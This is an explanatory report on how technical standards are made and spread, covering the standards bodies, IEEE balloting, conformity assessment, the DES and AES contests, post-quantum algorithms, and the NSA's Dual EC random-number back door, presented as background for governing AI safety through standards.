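# Technical standards and AI safety: how standards from bodies such as NIST and IEEE become international defaults

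## What is a technical standard, and who writes it?

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised organisation, called a standards body, publishes rules or characteristics for something that people make or do repeatedly, such as the pitch of a screw thread or the format of a radio signal. Most standards are used only within one trade or one country. A few become international defaults, which buyers, makers and governments in most countries use unless they have a reason not to. Two of the clearest examples come from US organisations that have no power to impose their standards abroad. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issued the encryption standards that banks, browsers and phones now use almost everywhere. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes 802.11,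 the family of standards behind Wi-Fi.

Researchers have asked for some years whether rules for AI safety could spread the same way. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) argues that they could, because the bodies that write international standards and the institutions that enforce them already exist. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi) draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards and reaches a narrower conclusion, that the established bodies are well suited to problems engineers already understand well but poorly suited to the newest ones. Much of this disagreement depends on what a standard is and who gets to vote on one.

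### Standards, laws and company policies

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish together. The current edition is ISO/IEC (2004), which both organisations confirmed in August 2024. Guide 2 defines a standard as a document that people have agreed by consensus and a recognised body has approved. The document gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for common and repeated use, and is intended to achieve the best order possible in the circumstances. The definition does not require anyone to comply with a standard.

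Compliance with a technical standard is voluntary. In trade law, a document that sets mandatory product requirements is called a "technical regulation". The two are easy to confuse, partly because the term "normative document" covers standards, codes of practice and regulations, as *Concepts, terms, definitions* from HZN, the Croatian national standards body, notes. A legislature or regulator makes a regulation and can punish those who break it, whereas a standards body can publish a standard but can't enforce it.

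A company's own policy has neither the force of law nor the consensus behind a standard. One firm writes it and can rewrite it. The safety frameworks in which AI developers describe how they will manage the risks of their most capable models are company policies, even when they look like standards. Documents that consortia or big retailers write for their own suppliers fall between company policies and standards. ISO's *International standards and “private standards”* (2010) says that some of these may be perfectly valid for their purpose, but that they do not follow the disciplines of a formal international standard. ISO has its own position to defend, and some scholars do count such documents as standards if they have international effect. Roberts and Ziosi keep to the Guide 2 sense because the wider one includes too many different kinds of document to analyse together.

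The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, defines standards in *Circular No. A-119, Revised*. The circular counts test methods, terminology and management practices as standards, but not professional standards of personal conduct or institutional codes of ethics.

Standards also differ in what they specify. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), gives the example of a water pipe. A performance standard states the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, but lets the maker choose the material. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter, so the maker cannot use stainless steel even if it works better. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where they can, which assumes that someone knows how to measure the performance.

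### The bodies that write them

NIST is a government agency, and nobody outside the government votes on what it issues. Its best-known documents are the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), rules for the computer systems of federal agencies. Taxpayer-funded NIST staff develop them, the public comments on drafts, and the Secretary of Commerce approves them. US copyright does not cover them, so anyone may copy them. NIST says it writes a FIPS only when the government has a compelling need, such as security or interoperability, and there is no acceptable industry standard. Not every FIPS is mandatory, and none applies to national security systems. According to a notice in NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS PUBS)*, a 2002 act ended agencies' ability to waive the mandatory ones. NIST also publishes guidelines that are not mandatory, and its staff sit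 on the committees of private standards bodies.

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) is one of those private bodies. Its parent is a non-profit organisation incorporated in New York, and no government authorises its work. Depending on the project, either individuals or organisations vote, and they pay a fee to do so. Meeting fees help to cover costs, and companies may also help fund meetings. 802.11 is therefore not a government standard, and IEEE needed no government's approval to publish it. Governments did help the standard, above all by opening the radio bands it uses.

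At ISO and IEC, each country has one vote, cast by its national body. *Standards at a glance*, a British guide from the AI Standards Hub, describes how the British Standards Institution sets up "mirror committees" that match the international ones. Experts on these committees agree on a national position, and a delegation takes it to the international meeting. A firm that wants to influence an ISO standard must therefore first persuade others in its own country, and a large country's vote counts for no more than a small one's. The two organisations run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which also handles AI. According to a foreword in ISO/IEC (1994), the committee's drafts needed approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that cast a vote before they could be published. The ISO/IEC directives add that consensus requires resolving substantial objections, so winning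 the vote is not meant to be enough. ISO and IEC hold copyright in the published standards, and readers usually have to buy them.

National bodies often adopt the finished text as their own standards. In February 2026, for example, ANSI's *Standards Action* (2026) announced a plan to adopt an ISO standard for dental impression materials word for word as an American standard. The US group had voted for the ISO version at ISO.

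The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a specialised agency of the United Nations, so its core members are states, though companies can also join directly rather than through a national standards body. Europe has regional counterparts to all three: CEN matches ISO, CENELEC matches IEC, and ETSI broadly matches ITU. The members of CEN and CENELEC are again national bodies. Their work carries unusual legal weight because the European Commission can request "harmonised" standards from them, and a firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the EU law in question.

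### From proposal to revision

IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* describes in unusual detail how IEEE develops a standard, and the steps give a fair idea of what "consensus" means in practice.

A committee that decides to start a project has six months to submit a Project Authorization Request to the IEEE SA Standards Board. Once the board approves the request, the committee announces the project and a working group begins drafting the standard. The group has four years, after which the committee must ask for an extension or risk losing the project. Meetings are open to all interested parties. Participants must disclose their employers and, where ownership may matter, the company that ultimately controls the employer. They may compare the relative costs of technical approaches, but competition law and IEEE's own rules bar them from discussing product prices or the terms of patent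 licences.

This kind of openness applies to those who take part. IEEE does not encourage journalists to attend meetings. Only officers may record a meeting, and they must delete the recording once they have written the minutes. Roberts and Ziosi found that for many standards bodies, the public has very little information on who proposed or drafted a standard.

When the draft is ready, the committee invites people to join a balloting group. Each member declares an interest category, such as producer, user or general interest, and no category may make up more than one third of the group. A group of individuals should have at least ten members. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days, and three conditions must hold for the draft to pass:

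- at least 75% of the group returns a ballot;
- fewer than 30% of the returned ballots are abstentions;
- at least 75% of the counted votes approve the draft.

Under the third condition, a "no" counts only if the voter gives reasons. Suppose a group has 100 members and 80 of them return ballots, of whom 8 abstain, 52 approve, 16 object with comments and 4 object without. The approval rate is 52 out of 68, or 76%, and the draft passes. If the four objections without comments counted, the rate would be 52 out of 72, or 72%, and the draft would fail. The rule encourages objectors to say what change would satisfy them, and the group handling the comments must then make a reasonable attempt to resolve each reasoned objection. Unresolved objections go back to all the voters, verbatim and with the objector's name, in a further ballot of at least ten days. A 60-day public review, in which anyone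 may comment but not vote, runs alongside the first ballot.

A minority cannot block a draft indefinitely. Once the draft has 75% approval and the required further ballots are over, it goes to a review committee along with the unresolved objections, and then to the Standards Board for approval. An ordinary standard lasts ten years, during which the committee can amend it. A revision starts with a new project request. For very new technologies, IEEE also offers "trial-use" standards, which expire after three years.

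These rules give only partial protection against capture by one company. The one-third cap applies to interest categories, and individuals choose their own category. In a ballot of individuals, several engineers from the same firm may each have a vote. Ballots of organisations are stricter because each organisation has one vote, and its representative must declare that it is not knowingly funding someone else's participation to influence the outcome. In both kinds of ballot, the committee must watch for dominance and report it, so much of the protection depends on whether its members are willing to accuse a colleague's employer.

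### How a voluntary document becomes binding

"Voluntary" means that publication alone obliges nobody. The obligation comes later and from someone else, which is why Cihon calls such standards "nominally voluntary".

The simplest way is a contract. A buyer requires in the order that the goods meet a certain standard, and a supplier who delivers something else is in breach. If the buyer is large enough, the effect reaches a whole industry. Roberts and Ziosi mention a "New Walmart Effect", in which leading firms demand certificates from every supplier upstream. They doubt that it would work as well for AI, because the customers of a general-purpose model are spread over many sectors and few of them have such leverage.

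Governments can require a standard through their purchasing rules or put it into law. A regulator that "incorporates a standard by reference" names the document in a regulation instead of copying out its contents, and everyone the regulation covers must then comply with a text that a private committee wrote. This saves the regulator from recreating the expertise, but if the document is under copyright, people may have to pay to read what the law requires of them. OMB asks agencies to consider that cost and to work with the publisher on cheaper access.

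A single standard can pass through several of these stages. In 2019 the Secretary of Commerce issued FIPS 140-3, which sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that carries out encryption. The standard refers to two ISO/IEC documents, one for the requirements and one for the tests, and NIST may add to or replace parts of them, according to a summary of the official notice by Corsec, a firm in the certification business. National bodies from many countries had voted on those documents as voluntary standards, and FIPS 140-3 made them conditions of doing business with the US government.

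Firms adopt network standards such as 802.11 without being required to, because others have adopted them. Enforced standards burden the adopter for other people's benefit, so they tend to need a law or a powerful customer to require them.

### Checking that a product meets the standard

Someone still has to establish that the product or organisation meets the standard. The general term for this is conformity assessment, and Carnahan and Phelps divide it into two main steps. An assessor first gathers evidence by testing samples, inspecting an installation or auditing records. Then somebody reviews the evidence and issues a statement that the requirements are met.

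If the manufacturer issues that statement, it is a supplier's declaration of conformity, which regulators generally accept where a faulty product would do little harm, or where they can punish the seller or get the product off the market. If an independent third party issues it, it is certification. In the United States, radio transmitters, including Wi-Fi routers, need certification from a private body that the Federal Communications Commission has approved. That body must also take later samples from the supplier or the market to check whether products still conform. Certifiers may need checking too, and an outside judgement that a laboratory or certifier is competent is called accreditation.

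A certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a coffee pot whose maker shows that it meets a safety standard for its cord; the buyer learns nothing about the heating element. Management-system standards can leave a similar gap, because they cover how an organisation runs a process, not what its product does. ISO 27001, on information security, is a common example, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. The auditor compares the organisation's policies and procedures with the standard and checks whether staff follow them. A company can pass such an audit and still sell a product with a serious flaw, because the auditor did not test the product.

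### The American preference for private standards

The US government has its own standards agency, but its policy is that federal agencies should use private consensus standards where these meet their needs. OMB first set out this policy in Circular A-119, issued in the early 1980s under President Reagan. Congress put the basic rule into section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, and OMB last revised the circular in January 2016 (OMB, 2016). The circular is still in use, as shown by a Department of Energy page from April 2026 with templates for the yearly reports to OMB.

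The rule covers both purchasing and regulation. An agency must use a voluntary consensus standard instead of one the government has written for itself, unless that would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical". An agency that makes an exception must report its reasons to OMB through NIST. To qualify, a standards body needs an open and balanced process, due process for objections, an appeals process, and consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Agencies must also take part in such bodies when this serves the public interest and their budgets allow it. OMB's stated reasons are largely economic. The government saves the cost of developing standards and gains access to private expertise.

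The exception is broad, however, because "impractical" includes cases where the private standard would be inadequate, ineffective or more burdensome than another. The circular also leaves agencies the power to decide what level of risk is acceptable, so a regulator may adopt a committee's test method but set its own safety threshold.

The policy has shrunk NIST's own catalogue. In 2000, the Secretary of Commerce approved the withdrawal of 33 FIPS because they were obsolete or had fallen behind current industry standards, according to NIST's *Announcing Approval of Withdrawal of Thirty-Three Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) Publications* (2000). Most of the 33 had adopted voluntary industry standards. Ten more were withdrawn in 2008 for similar reasons. Encryption is the field where NIST kept writing its own standards.

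## How did NIST's encryption standards become the world's default?

Encryption uses a secret number, called a key, to turn readable data into text that is unreadable without the key. The method for doing this is called a cipher, or encryption algorithm, and both ends of a connection have to use the same one. NIST has set ciphers and related methods for US agencies in three main rounds. The first produced the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, the second the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and the third began in 2016 with a search for algorithms that could withstand quantum computers.

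The fullest accounts of the first two rounds come from people with ties to NIST. Smid, the former official responsible for the AES project, wrote *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021). Leech, Ferris and Scott wrote *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (2018) under a NIST contract. Both accounts present AES as a success, though Leech and colleagues also found that many users were slow to adopt it.

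### The Data Encryption Standard

IBM designed DES in the early 1970s, and NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, published it in January 1977 as FIPS 46. DES is a symmetric block cipher, meaning that it encrypts and decrypts with the same key and works on one fixed-length block of data at a time, in this case 64 bits. Keys are 56 bits long, so there are 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, of them. An attacker who knows no shortcut can still try them one by one, which is called "brute force", and each extra bit of key length doubles the work.

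The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for making and breaking codes, worked closely with IBM on the design. It reportedly changed the S-boxes, the tables DES uses to substitute one string of bits for another, without explaining why. According to Leech and colleagues, this led some in the private sector to fear that the government had built in a back door. Critics also objected to the length of the key. A workshop NIST held in 1977 concluded that 48 bits would have been unacceptable, 56 were acceptable and 64 would have been better. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman kept challenging the key length for years.

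Banks adopted DES anyway. ANSI, the American standards institute, made it a national standard in 1981, and the banking industry's committee developed further standards based on it for managing keys and authenticating messages. DES protected transfers of funds between countries and the PINs that customers typed into cash machines. The number of cash machines in the United States grew from about 4,000 in 1975 to 200,000 in 1997. By the early 1990s, Smid writes, encryption products made in the US and elsewhere typically included DES.

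The US government did little to spread DES. Federal agencies could waive the standard, and several were slow to use it. The government also hindered its use abroad, through export rules that generally required American firms to cut the effective key from 56 bits to 40 in products they sold overseas. ISO's members voted in 1986 to make DES an international standard, but the United States voted against it. ISO then decided that ciphers were not a suitable subject for standards, so DES spread without ISO's help. It had a public specification and a large group of users, the banks, who needed their systems to work together.

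Faster computers made the 56-bit key too short. In 1997, thousands of computers working together found a DES key in 96 days, in a contest sponsored by the security firm RSA Laboratories. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two partners spent about $250,000 building a machine called Deep Crack, which found a key in 56 hours. At the same rate, it would have found a 40-bit export key in about three seconds. In 1999 Deep Crack and a network of almost 100,000 personal computers found a DES key in 22 hours.

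NIST reviewed DES about every five years, and organisations with a lot of DES equipment tended to ask it to keep the standard. But in 1999, NIST said it could no longer support ordinary DES for many uses and told agencies to use Triple DES in new systems. Triple DES runs the cipher three times with two or three different keys. With three keys, this gives about 112 bits of security, but encryption takes about three times as long.

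### From a secret cipher to an open contest

The government's first attempt to replace DES had gone badly. In 1993 it announced SKIPJACK, a classified cipher inside a tamper-resistant chip, and a "key escrow" system that would let government agents with a court order recover users' data. NIST made the scheme a federal standard in 1994. Outside cryptographers could not inspect the cipher, and a favourable report from five invited experts persuaded few people. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow protocol. Manufacturers expected foreign customers to refuse products that the US government could unlock. By 2001 key escrow was practically dead. SKIPJACK had the same official backing as DES, so federal approval was not enough to make a cipher popular.

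In January 1997 NIST announced an open contest for a new standard to replace DES, rather than settle for Triple DES or leave the job to industry. Several other ciphers were on the market, but none was the obvious replacement. At a workshop that April, participants asked for key sizes of 128 and 256 bits, so NIST avoided another argument over whether the government had chosen too short a key. The formal call in September required a cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Each team had to supply a complete specification, working code and its own analysis of known attacks. NIST wanted the winner to be royalty-free worldwide, so it asked the teams for legal statements and invited the public to report conflicting patents.

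NIST had no money to pay for outside research. It offered the winner the honour of designing the standard and everyone else a set of new ciphers to break and write papers about. This gave each design's strongest critics, including its competitors, a reason to check it for free. The NSA helped with analysis but chose not to enter its own cipher. NIST's staff had worried about what to do if the NSA reported a classified weakness, since they would have had to drop a candidate without saying why. They found no good answer, but the situation never arose.

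NIST received fifteen complete entries from teams in twelve countries. At the first conference, in California in August 1998, cryptographers in the audience proposed attacks while the designers were still presenting. By the second, in Rome the following March, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the fifteen, including Deutsche Telekom's. Attendees in Rome also filled in a feedback sheet on which ciphers should advance. NIST treated the result as unofficial, but the five finalists it announced that August were the five that attendees had ranked highest.

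| Finalist | Submitted by | Votes for minus votes against, Rome | Security margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, Belgium | +76 | adequate |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories, US | +73 | adequate |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and five others, US | +61 | high |
| MARS | IBM, US | +52 | high |
| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen, UK, Israel and Norway | +45 | high |

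The last column gives NIST's rating from 2000. All five ciphers repeat a scrambling step, called a round, many times. The security margin is roughly the gap between the number of rounds in the full cipher and the largest number anyone has managed to attack.

NIST published its criteria before the teams submitted anything. Security came first, followed by cost, which covered licensing, speed and memory, and then qualities such as simplicity and suitability for both hardware and software. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) explain in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that the selection team considered scoring each finalist numerically but decided against it because nobody agreed on the weights. The team therefore had to use its judgement, though it had 136 sets of public comments on the finalists, which anyone could read.

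At the last conference, in New York in April 2000, a panel of the finalists' designers had to name the cipher they favoured apart from their own. Rijmen chose RC6. The other four chose Rijndael, provided it had at least 18 rounds. NIST left it at 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length, and announced Rijndael as the winner in October 2000. Three of its rivals had a larger security margin, but NIST considered Rijndael's adequate and accepted it in exchange for a simpler cipher that ran well on everything from desktop computers to smart cards.

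Some people in Europe had expected IBM to win because it was American and had worked with NIST on DES. A Belgian winner made it harder to argue that the contest was rigged. NIST also chose only one winner. People who wanted several winners argued that a second cipher would be ready if someone broke the first. Manufacturers replied that customers would make them build in every winner, which would raise their costs and expose them to more patent claims. In a show of hands, most of the audience in New York supported a single algorithm. The standard became official in December 2001 as FIPS 197.

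### Checking that a product really uses AES

AES arranges each 128-bit block as a grid of 16 bytes. In each round it replaces every byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows, mixes the columns (except in the final round) and combines the result with a subkey derived from the main key. It combines them using XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If the data are 1100 and the subkey is 1010, every correct program produces 0110.

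The other steps are just as strict, so a given key and a given block of input have exactly one correct output. Testers can publish "test vectors", which are lists of keys and inputs with the output that each pair must produce. A developer runs the program on the list and compares the answers. Two firms can do this without ever speaking to each other. If both programs pass, each firm can expect to decrypt what the other encrypts, as long as they also agree on things like how to exchange keys. The check is quick and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the product.

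A correct answer shows only that the program computes AES, not that AES is hard to break. To judge that, people rely on the size of the key and on the failure of many experts to find a shortcut. A machine that could try every DES key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit AES key. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, which is why the years of public attacks mattered.

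A product can implement AES correctly and still store its keys insecurely, so NIST runs two levels of testing. One programme checks the algorithm by having the product encrypt and decrypt sets of data. The other, which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian government, applies FIPS 140 to the whole cryptographic module, including its key management and physical security. Accredited private laboratories do the testing. In 2018 there were 21 of them, some outside the United States.

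Industry participants told Leech and colleagues that a module certificate typically cost between $50,000 and $100,000, including fees, preparation and often consultants. The certificate generally lasted five years. It covers only the module. Microsoft, for instance, submits the library of encryption code inside Windows, not Windows itself, so a flaw elsewhere in the operating system could still expose the data.

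### Why AES spread beyond the US government

Federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive data, and they can no longer waive the rule as they could with DES. NIST regards unvalidated encryption as "providing no protection to the information or data". A firm that wants to sell encryption to agencies therefore needs a certificate as well as AES or another approved cipher, and once it has paid for both, it has little reason to build a different version for other customers. The number of AES implementations that NIST validated rose from 45 in 2002 to 1,057 in 2018.

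Private firms were under no such duty, but US laws on health records and bank customers' data pushed many of them towards encryption, and they looked to existing standards for guidance on which kind to use. Some buyers also valued the certificate itself. Suppliers surveyed by Leech and colleagues said that customers would pay more for a validated module.

Other standards bodies then wrote AES into their own documents. ISO, which had by then dropped its objection to standardising ciphers, included AES in ISO/IEC 18033-3. AES is the preferred block cipher for secure Wi-Fi networks under IEEE 802.11, and version 1.2 of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects connections to websites, requires implementations to support it. Many of these references date from 2005 to 2010 and cover products as different as road vehicles and digital cinema. A manufacturer following one of these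 standards could use AES without comparing ciphers.

AES was also free to license, and anyone could download the code. During the contest, export rules had allowed NIST to send its reference software abroad only to people who promised to use it for personal purposes. Programmers outside the United States wrote their own versions, which made the restriction pointless. In January 2000 the Department of Commerce relaxed the rules considerably, so American companies could sell strong encryption to most of the world by the time AES was ready. European and Japanese expert projects both included AES and Camellia, a Japanese design, in their lists of recommended ciphers.

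Speed also helped AES spread. In one laptop test, AES with a 128-bit key ran six times faster than Triple DES with three keys. Intel, AMD and other manufacturers later added instructions to their processors that carry out parts of AES directly. This made AES faster to run than a rival without such support, and anyone promoting a new cipher would have to persuade chipmakers to do the same work again. The NSA endorsed AES in 2003, when the government announced that it was strong enough for classified information, with the longer keys required for top secret material.

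It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. The survey asked when data centres first used AES, which gives a rough test of the federal duty's effect. The average was 2009 for public bodies and 2010 for private firms. The gap would probably be wider if the law were the main cause, but only seven federal respondents gave dates, so the comparison is weak evidence. The late dates are more striking, since AES had been a federal standard for about eight years before the average private respondent started using it.

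The main reason for the delay, at least in banking, was the cost of replacing equipment. The industry had only just moved from DES to Triple DES, a change that in 2008 cost between $700 and $2,000 per cash machine. Triple DES's longer keys had required changes to the keypads, the software and every database that stored keys. Moving to AES meant doing much of this again for an entirely different algorithm. NIST let Triple DES continue alongside AES, which spared these users a sudden, expensive change but also let them put it off. In 2017 NIST was still urging them to switch as soon as possible.

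### How much was AES worth?

Leech and colleagues tried to estimate the benefits. They imagined a history in which NIST had done nothing and the market had split between several ciphers until about 2005. In early 2018 they asked makers and users of encryption what this would have cost them, for example in slower processing, extra testing or more data breaches. They received 169 responses, of which 74 contained enough numbers to use.

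For those 74 respondents alone, the avoided costs came to about $875 million, against roughly $31 million that NIST had spent, a ratio of about 29 to 1. Both figures are in 2017 dollars, discounted to 1996 at 7% a year. The study then used a statistical model to estimate benefits for the other 95 respondents, which raised the ratio to 70 to 1. Scaling the results up to seven sectors of the US economy brought the benefits to $250 billion, or 1,976 times NIST's costs. NIST gave this last ratio in its announcement, and its director called the result an "outstanding return on investment".

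The $250 billion estimate depends on a weak extrapolation. The study divided the respondents' benefits in each sector by their organisations' share of the sector's jobs. The 13 health care respondents' organisations employed less than half a percent of that sector's workforce, so their estimated $555 million became $124 billion, about half of the total for the whole economy. This assumes that a hospital's savings from AES rise in line with its number of employees, and that 13 organisations that chose to answer a survey resemble all the others. The study's estimate of costs also leaves out the months of unpaid work by the cryptographers who designed and attacked the candidate ciphers, though it includes NIST's spending.

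The study describes even its largest figure as a lower bound. It assumes that without AES each organisation would have had to deal with only one additional cipher, and it leaves out sectors with fewer than ten respondents. These choices are cautious, but they don't fix the problem with the scaling. The figure of 29 to 1 is easier to defend, although it still relies on people's guesses about what would have happened without AES.

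Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, doubted that the benefits ran into billions, mainly because cryptographers would have come up with alternatives. He had led the team behind Twofish, one of the ciphers that lost to Rijndael, and the survey gives him some support because respondents named Twofish most often as the replacement. But only 19% thought that industry as a whole would have settled on one strong cipher, while 71% expected some kind of split. The contest's main contribution may have been to get everyone to agree on one of several good ciphers.

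### The search for post-quantum algorithms

NIST used the same approach in 2007, when it opened a contest for a new hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint. It chose a winner in 2012 and published the standard in 2015. The third large round of encryption standards, for a different part of cryptography, began in 2016.

Both sides need the same secret key before they can use AES. On the internet they usually agree on one with public-key cryptography, in which each user has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that stays secret. Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which show who sent a message. A sufficiently large quantum computer, a machine that calculates using the physics of very small particles, could break many of the public-key methods in use, but longer keys should be enough to keep AES secure. "Post-quantum" algorithms replace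 the vulnerable methods and run on ordinary computers.

In August 2016 NIST asked for comments on its requirements, and the next year it received 69 candidates that met them. Researchers again analysed the entries in public over several rounds. Smid reports that seven finalists and eight alternates remained by June 2021. This time NIST intended to choose several algorithms. In 2024 it issued the first three standards: FIPS 203 for agreeing on keys, and FIPS 204 and 205 for digital signatures. The process had taken about eight years, compared with five for AES.

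Several of the causes that helped AES apply here too, including the federal duty and a public specification. So does the difficulty of replacing old systems. At a National Academies workshop, a participant from Citigroup estimated that replacing a widely used cryptographic system takes at least three years, even when a well-tested successor is ready. Banks took much longer than that to give up Triple DES, even though a machine had already broken DES, the cipher inside it. Organisations are now being asked to pay to replace their public-key methods as protection against a computer that nobody has yet shown to exist.

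## What happened when trust in NIST's cryptography broke?

The AES contest took place in public, but NIST did not develop all its cryptography that way. In June 2006 it published Special Publication 800-90, a guideline describing four methods of generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG or "Dual EC", came from the NSA, and anyone who knew a certain secret number could predict its output. NIST removed it only in April 2014, as Checkoway and colleagues note in a talk on their study. By then it was also in an international standard and in dozens of commercial products.

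### How two points on a curve could hide a back door

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. A computer can collect only a little true randomness, for example from the timing of keystrokes, so a pseudorandom number generator stretches it into a long stream. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. Each time a program needs random data, the generator uses the state to compute an output and then a new state. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output, including future keys. Some outputs are public, because a browser and a website send each other random numbers unencrypted when they connect. The generator must therefore make it infeasible to work out the state from an output.

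Dual EC worked with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. A fixed rule for "adding" two points gives a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. A computer can do this multiplication quickly, but no known method can recover the multiplier from the result in a reasonable time. The guideline specified two points, P and Q. If the current state is s, the generator outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ and takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next state.

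An eavesdropper therefore sees roughly sQ and wants sP. If whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ, they can multiply the observed point by d to get d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, which gives them the next state without having to find s. For example, if d is 5 and s is 3, the observed point is 3Q, and five times that is 15Q, which equals 3P. The generator withholds 16 bits of each x-coordinate, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities and check them against later output.

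Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) point out in *Dual EC* that such a d always exists. The danger is that somebody knows it. A designer could have avoided this by deriving Q through a public procedure that left nobody knowing d.

### Nine years of warnings

In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the guideline's two NIST authors, asked an industry colleague, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for a random private key, which would let whoever held it work out d. He added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss that idea publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not seen why this mattered. In a draft of a parallel ANSI standard, he had asked the NSA's mathematicians to check the section on Dual EC because it was beyond his competence.

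Two employees of Certicom, a cryptography company, had found the weakness by January 2005. Their patent application, with examples of how to exploit it, became public in July 2006, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a web page by researchers who study the affair. Kelsey recalled that Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the problem with the ANSI committee in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised against it and refused to certify products that used such points.

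Researchers in Norway and the Netherlands found a separate flaw in Dual EC in 2006. Its output was biased, meaning some values were more likely than others. Releasing fewer bits at each step would have reduced the bias and also closed the back door, but NIST published the method unchanged.

Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow presented the possible back door at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting it. That November, Schneier warned readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers, and it left Dual EC in the guideline.

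On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a $250 million-a-year programme whose aims included influencing commercial products and encryption standards. According to the *Times*, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers found. NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC that month and reopened the guideline for public comment.

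### Did the NSA do it deliberately?

It is well documented that the NSA contributed the algorithm and supplied the points, and that NIST's certification rules required those points. Johnson's email is evidence that the NSA also suppressed a safer alternative. No public document contains d, and nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept it or used it to read anyone's messages. Those claims are inferences, and experts state them with different degrees of confidence. Bernstein and colleagues describe a deliberate and coordinated attack on standards. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, wrote in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014) that the NSA "may have" built the back door on purpose.

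A deliberate back door is more likely than the innocent explanation that Richard George, a former senior NSA official, gave in 2014. He said the agency wanted the method in the standard for its own use, assumed nobody else would choose something so slow, and had no objection to others using different points. This would explain why the NSA wanted its existing equipment certified, but not why Johnson had to keep quiet about a safer Q. It also doesn't fit a Reuters report from December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security firm RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products.

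### From ISO to Juniper's firewalls

ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005, a year before NIST did. Its committee had first drafted a standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted in 2003 approved that draft. The United States was the only country to object to the whole document. It attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC, and ISO used this as the basis for its standard. Giving each country one vote offered little protection when the other members accepted a ready-made text from the country with the most expertise. The high price of ANSI and ISO documents also discouraged outside researchers from checking them.

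Dual EC then spread into products through certification. NIST told its reviewers that more than 50 validated modules included the method, though many users may never have switched it on. RSA made it the default in its BSAFE software library. RSA's chairman said in 2014 that the market for these tools was increasingly the federal government and its suppliers, and that the default helped meet certification requirements. Federal demand had also helped spread AES.

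Checkoway and colleagues tested how easily someone who knew d could exploit Dual EC in TLS connections to websites. They did not have the real d, so they replaced the standard points in four software libraries with points for which they knew d. They then measured how long, at worst, a cluster of 16 processors would need to break a connection.

| Library | Dual EC the default? | Longest time needed |
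|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE, C version | yes | about 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE, Java version | yes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | no | 63 minutes, or 183 if the attacker sees only one connection |
| OpenSSL, with a bug fixed | no | from about 1 second to 83 minutes or more, depending on what the attacker knows about the server |

The differences come from harmless-looking details, such as whether the software saves unused random bytes for the next request. A bug prevented the certified version of OpenSSL from running Dual EC at all, so the researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack the software. They scanned the internet and found only 720 servers with the distinctive pattern of the Java version of BSAFE. Another 2.7 million servers appeared to use Microsoft's library, which did not use Dual EC by default. The number of websites exposed to this attack may therefore have been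 small.

The best-documented harm involved Juniper Networks, whose NetScreen devices protect companies' private connections. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened from nearly a decade of the company's software releases. In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC with its own Q, and it has never explained how it generated that point. The software was supposed to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack, but a programming error made it skip that step. The same release lengthened the random numbers that the device sent unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32, which exceeds the 26 or so bytes an attacker needs.

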